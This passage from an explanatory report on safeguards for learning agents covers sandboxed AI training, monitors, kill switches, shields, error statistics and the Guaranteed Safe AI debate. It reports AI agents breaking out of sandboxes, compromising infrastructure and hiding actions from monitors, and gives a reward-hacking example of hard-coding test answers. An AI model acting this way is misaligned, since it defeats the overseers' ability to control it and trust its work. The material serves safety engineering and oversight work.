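The dissenting report is probably the most useful part, because a team that wants its run to go ahead may not question its own assumptions. But the reviewers all work for the company that benefits from the training, and the guidelines don't cover how the company later uses the model, internally or externally. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be a very large improvement.

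### Training resumes under tighter control

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access. The company had first red-teamed the new environments by setting teams of AI agents to break out of them, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* list escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. Such findings are useful if they lead to repairs, but they also show that the first version of the new defences had holes.

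METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

By November, the company had also built a more dependable way of stopping a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how it works:

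1. Every research job registers with Control Room and gets an identifier. A job that involves agents needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, it refuses. The job may keep running, but the agent can't produce another command.

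With OpenAI's Control Room, stopping a model no longer depends on the training run shutting itself down correctly. If Control Room breaks or an attacker disables it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest. The stop takes 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

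In the example with 10,000 copies, the agents could run about 35,000 commands in 35 seconds. If detection again takes 15 minutes, they could run 900,000 before the alert, so faster detection would now prevent more commands than a faster stop. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

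OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that training frontier models without live internet access is the responsible approach for now. OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring most during training, because that is when it knows least about how the model will behave. Each model must pass a safety review before internal use and another before release.

Governments have so far offered advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October. The practices include shutting agents down when the monitors fail, and checking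 that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.

### Rules that a program can enforce

Some of these safeguards need no judgment about the agent's intentions. A program can check which tool a command uses, which computer it connects to and which files it changes. In the temporal logic used for the water tank, a specification might be

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{call} \rightarrow \text{tool} \in A) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{connect} \rightarrow \text{destination} \in D)\\
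&\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{write} \rightarrow \text{folder} \in W) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{read secret} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{connect})
\end{aligned}$$

A, D and W are lists of permitted tools, destinations and folders. The last rule forbids any connection once the agent has read a secret file. All four are safety properties, so a simple automaton can detect a violation as it happens. For the last rule, the automaton only has to store whether the agent has read a secret file. A program can apply such rules before each command runs, and the agent cannot change the result by arguing.

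The US agencies recommend keeping a strict list of permitted destinations and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Anthropic asks outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Since October, OpenAI's list of internet destinations for frontier training has been empty. An empty list is the easiest to check, but it rules out tasks that need the live web, so engineers have to build offline substitutes.

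These rules are weaker than a shield because they don't look ahead. Looking ahead would require a model of everything a program might do on a real computer network, and nobody has one. In July, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service that their sandbox let them use. A rule that checks only the first destination of a connection would have allowed each visit to that service. In September, the rule against internet access was right, but the software that enforced it had a gap.

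The specification also has to apply to what programs do. If a permitted tool runs arbitrary code, checking the tool's name is almost no help in determining its effect. Engineers therefore enforce the rules for files and connections in the operating system and the network, so that the rules cover every program the agent writes.

A written instruction can state the same limits, but it works only if the agent follows it. Anthropic recommends telling an agent "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. An agent that is told it has no access and then finds a connection may conclude that the systems it reaches aren't real. OpenAI found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in a test modelled on the July incident. The test doesn't separate the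 effect of the instructions from that of the software.

There is less evidence on enforcement. Anthropic searched recent transcripts of evaluations run in its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models taking advantage of misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside them. Both companies' results come from evaluations, so they don't measure how often agents would break the rules over a whole training run.

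Many kinds of misbehaviour don't break any rule of this sort. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and the rules stop it from changing the test files. It can still read the tests and write a program that prints the expected answers for those particular lists. In doing so, it uses only a permitted tool, changes only its own files and makes no network connections. To detect the cheating, a person or a monitor has to read the program and understand what the task was for.

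## Testing the safeguard and counting mistakes

A monitor that judges an agent's intentions will sometimes be wrong, as will a learned blocker or a shield with a faulty model. Reviewers approving a training run need to know how often the safeguard fails and how much evidence supports that figure. They can conclude little from a report of an accurate blocker or a million steps without an accident unless they know how the team counted errors and accidents.

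### Misses and false alarms

A blocker misses when it allows a catastrophic action and raises a false alarm when it stops a harmless one. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, 100 of them catastrophic, and the blocker has a miss rate of 1 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Proposed actions | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 catastrophic | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless | about 20,000 | about 980,000 |

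The safeguard fails to prevent one catastrophe, which is unacceptable if the aim is zero. Only about one in 200 blocked actions is dangerous, so a person reviewing the blocks sees almost only false alarms and may start to dismiss them all.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. This blocker makes the right decision 98 per cent of the time, but a blocker that never stopped anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. A reviewer should ask for the two error rates separately, and for the number of catastrophic examples used to calculate the miss rate.

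Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the blocker's threshold. The invented figures below show the usual pattern when different thresholds are applied to the same million actions.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Catastrophes allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1 on average | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

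The effect on learning depends on which harmless actions the blocker stops. If the charging dock is beside the stairs, a blocker that stops every move in that direction keeps the robot from docking, even if the blocker's overall false-alarm rate is low. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield can rule out the best safe action. A strict shield can have the same effect without error. In the Snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues found that a shield with a threshold of 0.01 kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

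Saunders and colleagues advise starting with a strict blocker, but *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) started with a permissive shield that relied on a learned model, and lowered the shield's risk threshold from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. A permissive start may help the agent learn, but it is the wrong choice if even one mistake is unacceptable.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard gets through n trials without a violation. If each trial has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

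$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For very small n, the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a violation | Highest plausible rate per trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

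A million steps without a violation don't support a claim of one violation in a billion steps. An agent that averaged one violation in a million steps, a thousand times that rate, would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same record. A robot making 20 decisions a second would need almost five years to complete three billion steps. Claims about such low rates have to rest mainly on a proof, with tests to check its assumptions.

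The same rule applies to a blocker's miss rate, except that only catastrophic examples count as trials. The blocker must catch about 300 of them without a miss before we can conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent. At the pace of the Pong experiment, a person would need about 11 hours to collect 300 examples, and far longer once the agent attempts fewer catastrophes.

If one violation occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. A team that finds and repairs the fault can start a new count for the repaired version, but it should report the earlier tests too. If it tests 20 equally bad versions and shows the reviewer only the one that passed, the 95 per cent confidence no longer holds.

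### Why a changing agent is harder to test

Consecutive steps are rarely independent. If a robot spends a million steps parked in a corner, those steps provide almost no evidence about how it behaves near the stairs. Counting whole episodes as trials is usually safer, provided that they start in varied conditions and problems don't carry over from one to the next.

Learning causes a more serious problem, because every update changes the policy and can change the chance of a violation. A clean record over the first million steps therefore doesn't show that later policies are safe. The Road Runner blocker, for example, kept deaths rare for most of 16 million frames before the agent found a way around it.

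To test a finished policy, engineers can switch off learning and run it for many separate episodes. The result applies to that policy in those conditions, so it goes out of date if the policy is trained further. To test whether training itself is safe, they have to treat each complete training run as one trial. Researchers often repeat an experiment only five times, and five clean runs are compatible with a 45 per cent chance of a violation in the next one. Bringing that figure below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean runs, which is feasible for a small simulation but rarely for a real robot.

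### What to record during training

An agent can finish training with a low violation rate after doing a lot of harm earlier. Suppose it has one violation per 100 steps during its first million steps and one per 100,000 during the next nine million. It has 10,090 violations in total, 10,000 of them in the first tenth of training. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* therefore reports the total number of violations during training separately from the average per episode in later tests.

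A reviewer should ask for a log that covers the whole run.

| What to record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Violations, with the time and severity of each | How much harm training caused, and when |
| Attempted violations, whether stopped or not | What the agent might do without the safeguard |
| Interventions, including false alarms | How much the agent relies on the safeguard |
| Near misses, such as the smallest distance from a wall in each episode | How close the agent came to a violation |
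| Reward lost compared with an agent that has no safeguard | How much the safeguard interferes with the task |

Interventions and attempted violations are different counts, because some interventions are false alarms and some attempts get through. To find these errors, someone has to check samples of both blocked and allowed actions. In the example with a million actions, a random sample of the allowed ones would almost certainly leave out the single miss. Checking actions that scored just below the threshold is more likely to find it, although a blocker can also give a violation a score far below the threshold.

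In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) use the size of a safety filter's correction to measure how unsafe the proposed action was. They also watch for "chattering", in which the agent keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, so the machine moves jerkily. Chattering would not appear in a log that recorded only violations, because the filter prevents them.

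A fall in the number of interventions is a good sign only if other measures also improve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose filter made large corrections early in training, though the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes were cut short. Later, the corrections became smaller and the episodes longer, which suggests that the agent had learned to drive. If interventions had fallen while near misses increased, the agent would more likely have found dangerous situations that the filter didn't detect.

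Averages can also rank methods in the wrong order. On a swimming task, Wagner and colleagues found that their algorithm had an average cost of 0.87 per episode, compared with 0.14 for an older method called CUP. But 98 per cent of their algorithm's episodes had no violation, compared with 90 per cent of CUP's. Its higher average came from a few bad episodes. If a single violation is a catastrophe, the share of episodes without one is the better measure.

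They also calculate a "safe reward", which counts an episode's reward as zero if the episode contains a violation. On the Car Goal task, a method called FOCOPS earned an average reward of 6.0, compared with 2.1 for their algorithm. But only 27 per cent of FOCOPS's episodes had no violations, and its safe reward was 1.6, compared with 1.4 for their algorithm. Both measures describe policies late in training, so they don't replace a count of all violations during training.

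The comparison with an agent that has no safeguard has to be fair. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, reran published experiments from their original code and found three common problems:

- The protected agents started from easier positions.
- The ordinary agents had to go on learning after crashes from which no real machine could recover.
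- The researchers had tuned the settings only for their own method.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use their filter to choose safe starting positions, which can be a sensible precaution. But the ordinary agent should then start from the same positions, and the results apply only to those positions.

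### Injecting faults

A safeguard can have a perfect record because nothing went wrong while it was in use. Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see whether the safeguard works. Suppose the car from the earlier example brakes fully as soon as it can. It is 12 m from a wall, travelling at 10 m/s according to its sensors, and can brake at 5 m/s².

| Injected fault | Distance left when braking begins | Distance needed | Result |
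|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m | 10 m | Stops 2 m from the wall |
| Brakes respond 0.3 seconds late | 9 m | 10 m | Hits the wall at 3.2 m/s |
| Distance reading is 1 m too high | 11 m | 10 m | Stops 1 m from the wall |
| Speed reading is 0.5 m/s too low | 12 m | 11.03 m | Stops about 1 m from the wall |
| Both readings are wrong | 11 m | 11.03 m | Hits the wall at 0.5 m/s |

The car survives either sensor error alone but not both together, so engineers should test combinations of faults as well. They should also freeze the camera image, disconnect a sensor and shut down the program that runs the safeguard. In each case, the machine should switch to its fallback action instead of relying on old readings or taking unchecked actions. The fallback needs its own test because it can fail too, as OpenAI's stopping mechanism did in September 2026.

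A fallback that works in ordinary conditions may fail at the edge of the safe set, where the safeguard is most likely to need it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tests a learned filter both from normal starting positions and from positions on runs where the filter had trouble. Training of the filter ends when episodes stop getting longer. This rule is convenient for researchers, but a reviewer would also need an absolute standard, because a filter can stop improving while still unsafe.

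The link between the real environment and the model needs testing too. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, users normally write the function that translates each observation into a state of the shield's model. If this function swapped a robot's two coordinates, the shield would correctly calculate which actions were safe, but for a square the robot wasn't in. Engineers can find such errors by placing the robot in known positions and checking which state the shield receives.

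Rewarding an agent for violations is a demanding test of a safeguard, because the agent then searches for weaknesses that ordinary training might reach only after millions of steps. The Pong blocker passed an easier version of this test, in which the agent had earned such rewards only before it met the blocker. Continuing the rewards while the blocker was in place would make the test harder, because the agent could then learn from the blocker's errors. A safeguard that stops one such agent might still fail against another. If an agent does get past the safeguard, it has found a flaw, but its success rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would find the same flaw.

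These tests should take place in simulation or with a harmless substitute for the danger. For example, engineers could put a line of tape on a flat floor and treat it as the top of the stairs.

### Performance after the safeguard is removed

An agent that trains behind a safeguard never experiences the consequences of its blocked actions. Unless it is penalized for proposing them, it may have no reason to stop. It also gets no practice recovering from states outside the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent can ignore the filter during training and still reach the best possible safe performance. But that result applies with the filter in place, and the policy could be dangerous without it.

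Hamilton and colleagues measured this dependence by training 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. They used ten random seeds for each setup and tested every finished policy 100 times, with and without its safeguard. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO and one type of safeguard, which switched to a backup controller when necessary.

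| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with safeguard | Success without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, removing the safeguard cut the success rate by more than half, and the penalty only partly solved the problem. The pendulum agents probably did well because their reward was highest when the pendulum was upright, far from the safety limit. The docking agents earned reward for getting closer to the other spacecraft, while the safeguard kept them from approaching too fast. Failures included running out of time and flying too far away, as well as crashing.

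Dependence on the safeguard also varied with the random seed, so one good run doesn't show that a training method avoids it. The agents that most consistently performed well without a safeguard had trained without one and been penalized for violations. Training this way is useful in simulation, but on a real spacecraft it would mean allowing accidents during training.

Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield repeatedly during training and again at the end. Every 10,000 steps, they paused learning and had the current policy play 1,000 games of Snake without a shield. Agents trained without a shield collided less often in these tests than agents trained with one. For a cautious snake that concentrated on collecting apples, penalizing blocked moves during training substantially reduced collisions under a strict shield but not under a permissive one.

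A policy that passes such a test may still fail when conditions change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), an unshielded policy balanced a pole on a cart with perfect safety. When the researchers lengthened the task, its chance of staying safe fell almost to zero, while a shielded policy stayed at 100 per cent. Reviewers should therefore ask for tests without the safeguard in several conditions. These tests are useful even if the safeguard will be kept, because they also show what could happen if it fails.

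Some policies do work without their safeguard. *CBF-RL* trained a policy in simulation with a filter and safety rewards, then ran it on a real humanoid robot without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs safely. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn the limits itself, but a demonstration can't show that failures are rare.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests removing the shield gradually by lowering the probability that it is active. The agent receives a negative reward when it takes an action the shield would have blocked. When the probability is 90 per cent, about one attempted violation in ten goes ahead, so the method is suitable only for violations that the designers can tolerate.

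## Choosing between specification and oversight, or combining them

A team that can test its safeguards still has to decide which kind to build. Specifications and overseers rely on different knowledge, so one may work on a task where the other would fail.

| | Specification, with a shield or safety filter | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed beforehand | A precise list of harms and a model of how actions lead to them | The ability to recognise a harm that is about to happen |
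| Mistakes covered | Every route to a listed harm that the model contains, including routes nobody has seen | Any harm the overseer recognises in time, listed or not |
| Speed of response | Almost immediate if a program did the calculation in advance | From about a second to many minutes |
| Cost as the task grows | Rises steeply with the number of quantities in the model | Rises with the number of actions to watch |
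| What the guarantee rests on | A proof and the truth of its assumptions | Attention and judgement, which only tests can measure |
| Typical failure | A missing harm or a wrong model, with the same error every time | A lapse, a late reaction or a misjudgement of something new |

A specification works in unfamiliar situations because the backward search covers every state in the model, including those no agent has visited. A delivery drone's shield can prevent a collision at a street corner where no drone has flown. But the search starts from the states that the designers marked as forbidden, so the shield won't stop the drone from frightening a horse if they never thought of that.

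A person watching the flight can tell from general knowledge, which nobody had to write down, that the horse is about to bolt. That knowledge also has gaps, so someone who has never seen a drone's downdraught lift a market awning may approve a descent that lifts one.

People are also slow. The overseers in the Pong experiment needed 0.8 seconds for each decision, and a drone flying at 8 metres a second covers more than 6 metres in that time. People also find it hard to stay alert for hours when almost nothing happens.

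A shield may be impossible to compute for a complicated street, but once it exists, checking another million actions takes very little extra computation. An overseer needs hardly any preparation for the same street but has to watch for every hour of flying.

An error in a specification recurs whenever the same situation comes up, so it can do a lot of damage before anyone finds it, but it only has to be fixed once. A tired overseer makes scattered errors, and correcting one does little to prevent the next.

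### The best case for each

Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-written rules for recognising dangerous actions do not scale to complex settings where accidents are diverse. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. A list of banned words would have missed many insults and blocked many innocent sentences, but a person reading the tweets before they were posted could have stopped most of the offensive ones.

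A shield can have a model of the environment even if the agent doesn't, and the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2017 prevented every violation for such agents. Saunders and colleagues' claim, made the same year, that human intervention was the only way to prevent all catastrophes for agents without a model is therefore too strong. The claim is fair where nobody can write an adequate model, but the variety that makes an environment hard to write rules for also causes problems for a learned blocker, as it did in Road Runner.

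*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues for specification because it allows safety to be proved and kept separate from performance. The specification doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so a team can change the reward, retrain the agent or replace it without reopening the safety argument. The reward can also be simpler, because the agent doesn't have to learn rules that the shield enforces. Neural networks are good at approximating things that nobody understands well enough to write down, so they can handle those while the shield handles the rest.

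That last condition is the weak point. The article says the problem must be well understood, and it lists how to get a reliable model and how to keep guarantees in a changing world among the open questions. The choice between specification and oversight therefore depends mostly on whether someone can describe the harm and its causes before training starts.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

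Researchers have had the same argument about much more powerful systems. In a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that advanced AI should act on the world only through a checking system with three parts. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises them:

- A world model describes what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
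- A safety specification states which results are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the model, within stated limits.

This is close to a post-shield, but for systems that might design a drug or run a power grid. It is desirable because testers can't try every input or every situation in which people will use the AI, so tests alone can't support a rigorous guarantee.

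Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the real world rarely fits such a model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with the rules, a program would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson points out that the proofs for NASA's Perseverance lander covered its onboard software and did not guarantee a safe landing on Mars. He argues that if nobody can guarantee that drones will never harm people, a guarantee that an AI will never escape human control is even less likely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that predicting which DNA is dangerous would take knowledge far beyond the state of the art.

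Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still be safe to rely on, as long as its errors are on the side of caution. For example, one could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, without simulating a human body. But this rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies. An overly strict shield likewise blocks useful actions, and for a complicated system a cautious model may permit almost nothing.

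Steve Omohundro, one of the position paper's authors, offers a simpler answer for DNA in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a program would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. The program would enforce the list quickly and every time without any knowledge of biology, because people would already have judged which sequences to allow.

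The critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. Computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that proving safety in an open world is impossible because it would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Dickson makes a related charge, that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead limit the probability of a harmful outcome. That helps with harms people can name, but nobody can calculate the probability of a harm that is missing from the model.

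Ammann proposes specifications that forbid particular conditions in a particular setting, not a general definition of harm, much as the tank's rules forbid an overflow. Ammann says the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. This concession answers much of the criticism but greatly narrows the proposal. A grid operator can write down the permitted range of voltages, but nobody can specify every way of upsetting or injuring a passer-by.

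One commenter on the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they defend the proposal's feasibility and about powerful general AI when they defend its importance. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old. The complaint about scope is fair, because success on a power grid would be weak evidence that the approach works for an AI that persuades people. His claim that a guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a running system is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong.

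### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. It originally planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for building models and proofs. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting that team. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

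Ammann has since become programme director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to open-source tools for modelling and verification. The programme first aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

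It is easier to prove things about software than about a town or a human body, because engineers have the exact text of the program they want to verify. A verified firewall would be valuable and could help contain an agent during training, but it wouldn't show whether anyone can model the physical world well enough for proofs about it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

The revised plan also relies on people more than the word "guaranteed" suggests. As AI produces more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend on the specifications and their assumptions, which people have to understand and check. ARIA is therefore paying for tools that help reviewers find counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Specification on this scale also needs overseers, although they work before the system acts.

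### A delivery drone that learns in a town

Suppose a company wants a drone to keep learning while it delivers parcels. The company can write safety rules for buildings, other aircraft and the battery, so a shield enforces them. The company can't list every way the drone could harm a bystander, so a person oversees the parts of the flight near people. The drone signals for help when it encounters something unfamiliar.

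The battery rule has to allow for the time a person takes to answer. Suppose flying or hovering uses at most 3 per cent of the charge per minute, landing uses 4 per cent, the nearest landing pad is m minutes away and an answer takes up to w minutes. The shield then requires

$$\text{charge} \ge 3(m + w) + 4$$

With w at 1, a drone that has 31 per cent left and is 5 minutes from the pad needs 22 per cent. The shield lets it fly another minute away, after which it has 28 per cent and needs 25. The shield blocks a second minute because the drone would then have 25 per cent and need 28. A rule that ignored waiting would allow that second minute. If the drone then hovered for a minute to ask for help, it would have 22 per cent left, and flying back and landing could take 25.

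The overseer approves every descent below 30 metres before it starts, then watches it. Suppose the overseer takes 2 seconds to react and the drone can brake at 4 m/s². At 8 m/s, the drone travels 16 metres before it starts to brake and 8 more before it stops, which is most of the descent. At 2 m/s, it stops within 4.5 metres. The specification should therefore limit speed near the ground so that the overseer has time to act.

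Each decision then goes through the same steps:

1. The shield lists the actions that keep the drone clear of collisions and within reach of a pad.
2. The agent picks one. If the scene is unfamiliar, such as a street market in a square that is usually empty, it hovers and asks a mentor, who picks from the same list.
3. Near the ground, the overseer can veto the choice and order the drone to stop.
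4. The shield checks the final action again just before the drone carries it out.

A stop order is useful only if stopping is safe. If the drone is crossing another aircraft's path, hovering could cause a collision. The designers can address this by including the overseer in the shield's model of the environment and assuming that a stop order may arrive at any moment. The backward search then removes every position near the ground from which the drone couldn't stop safely.

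The agent may also fail to notice that a scene is unfamiliar, and then it won't ask. The overseer, who must approve each descent, may still catch the problem. If the overseer keeps vetoing descents near horses, the company can add a minimum distance from horses to the specification. It has to land the drone before recomputing the shield, since the new rule may leave the drone outside the safe set. Over time, the shield can prevent harms that only a person recognised at first, provided that the drone's camera can reliably detect them.

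A second safeguard against the same harm may add little if both fail in the same situations. Suppose the shield misses 1 in 100 dangerous approaches to a horse and the overseer misses 1 in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 2,000. But if the shield's misses all happen in fog, and the overseer relies on the same camera, both may miss the same 1 in 100. In that case, adding a second camera on the ground could help more than improving the algorithm.

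### When the safeguards disagree

The company should decide before the first flight how to resolve conflicts between the shield and the overseer, because there is no time to do so in the air. A sensible default is to let either one block an action, without allowing the other to override the block.

| Conflict | Which prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or mentor chooses an action that the shield forbids | The shield | The mentor may not know about the battery or an aircraft out of view |
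| The shield permits an action, but the overseer objects | The overseer | The specification covers only the harms that someone listed |
| The mentor recommends a descent, but the overseer objects | The overseer | A needless stop costs a little time, while a wrong descent could injure someone |
| The overseer orders a manoeuvre that the shield forbids | The shield, which carries out the closest permitted action | Avoiding one harm could cause another that the overseer can't see |

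The last rule is the hardest to accept. Suppose a child runs under the drone and the overseer orders it straight up, into the path of another aircraft. The shield should send it sideways instead. But if the shield blocks a climb because its map still shows a crane that was removed last week, its proof no longer holds for the actual town, and following the shield could hurt the child.

A trained pilot therefore needs a separate control that bypasses the shield when the model is clearly wrong. Using it should end the training flight, and the drone should stay on the ground until engineers have found the error. If pilots use the control routinely, the company is relying on their judgement and can no longer claim the shield's guarantee.

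### When no safe action is left

Suppose one of the drone's battery cells fails and the charge drops from 31 to 10 per cent, with the pad still 5 minutes away. The drone may need 19 per cent to reach it and land, so every option could break a rule. A shield that falls back on the least risky action needs a more precise definition of "least risky" over a town, because coming down in a river and coming down in a crowd both count as crashes.

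The designers can rank the harms instead. The program first keeps the actions with the lowest risk to people, then narrows those to the ones with the least risk to property, and considers damage to the drone last. The drone would probably ditch in the river. Ranking the harms requires the model to estimate each kind separately. Learning should also stop at that point, since the agent has nothing useful to try.

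If a program finds before training that no action is safe even from the starting position, the company has to relax a rule or change the task. It might accept a smaller distance from walls, but it shouldn't accept a higher risk to people just so that some action counts as safe. Flying only along the river or carrying lighter parcels would be better.

### When to keep training out of the real world

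A company shouldn't train an agent among people if nobody can specify the serious harms and no overseer could recognise them in time. The same applies if the agent has no safe way to stop while it waits for help.

Even a good overseer may not be enough when training is long. Suppose the drone needs 50,000 training flights, and the company wants at least a 95 per cent chance that none of them seriously injures anyone. The risk per flight can then be at most about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 3 million flights without a serious injury. The shield's proof doesn't cover harms that only the overseer can recognise, so the company can't show that a heavy drone over busy streets meets this limit. It could use a drone too light to injure anyone seriously, or train away from busy streets.

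Simulation is the obvious alternative, and it works well for wind, buildings and batteries. Saunders and colleagues warn that it works less well for people, who change their behaviour in response to the machine. Yet safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Children may start chasing a delivery drone once they learn that it carries parcels, for example, and a simulator won't include this unless someone has thought of it.

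The company could let the agent learn to fly in simulation, then over an empty airfield, and switch learning off before the drone flies over the town. The finished policy would still need a shield and an overseer, but its test results would no longer go out of date with every update. Deliveries could go to fenced landing pads, so the agent never has to decide whether it is safe to land beside a person.
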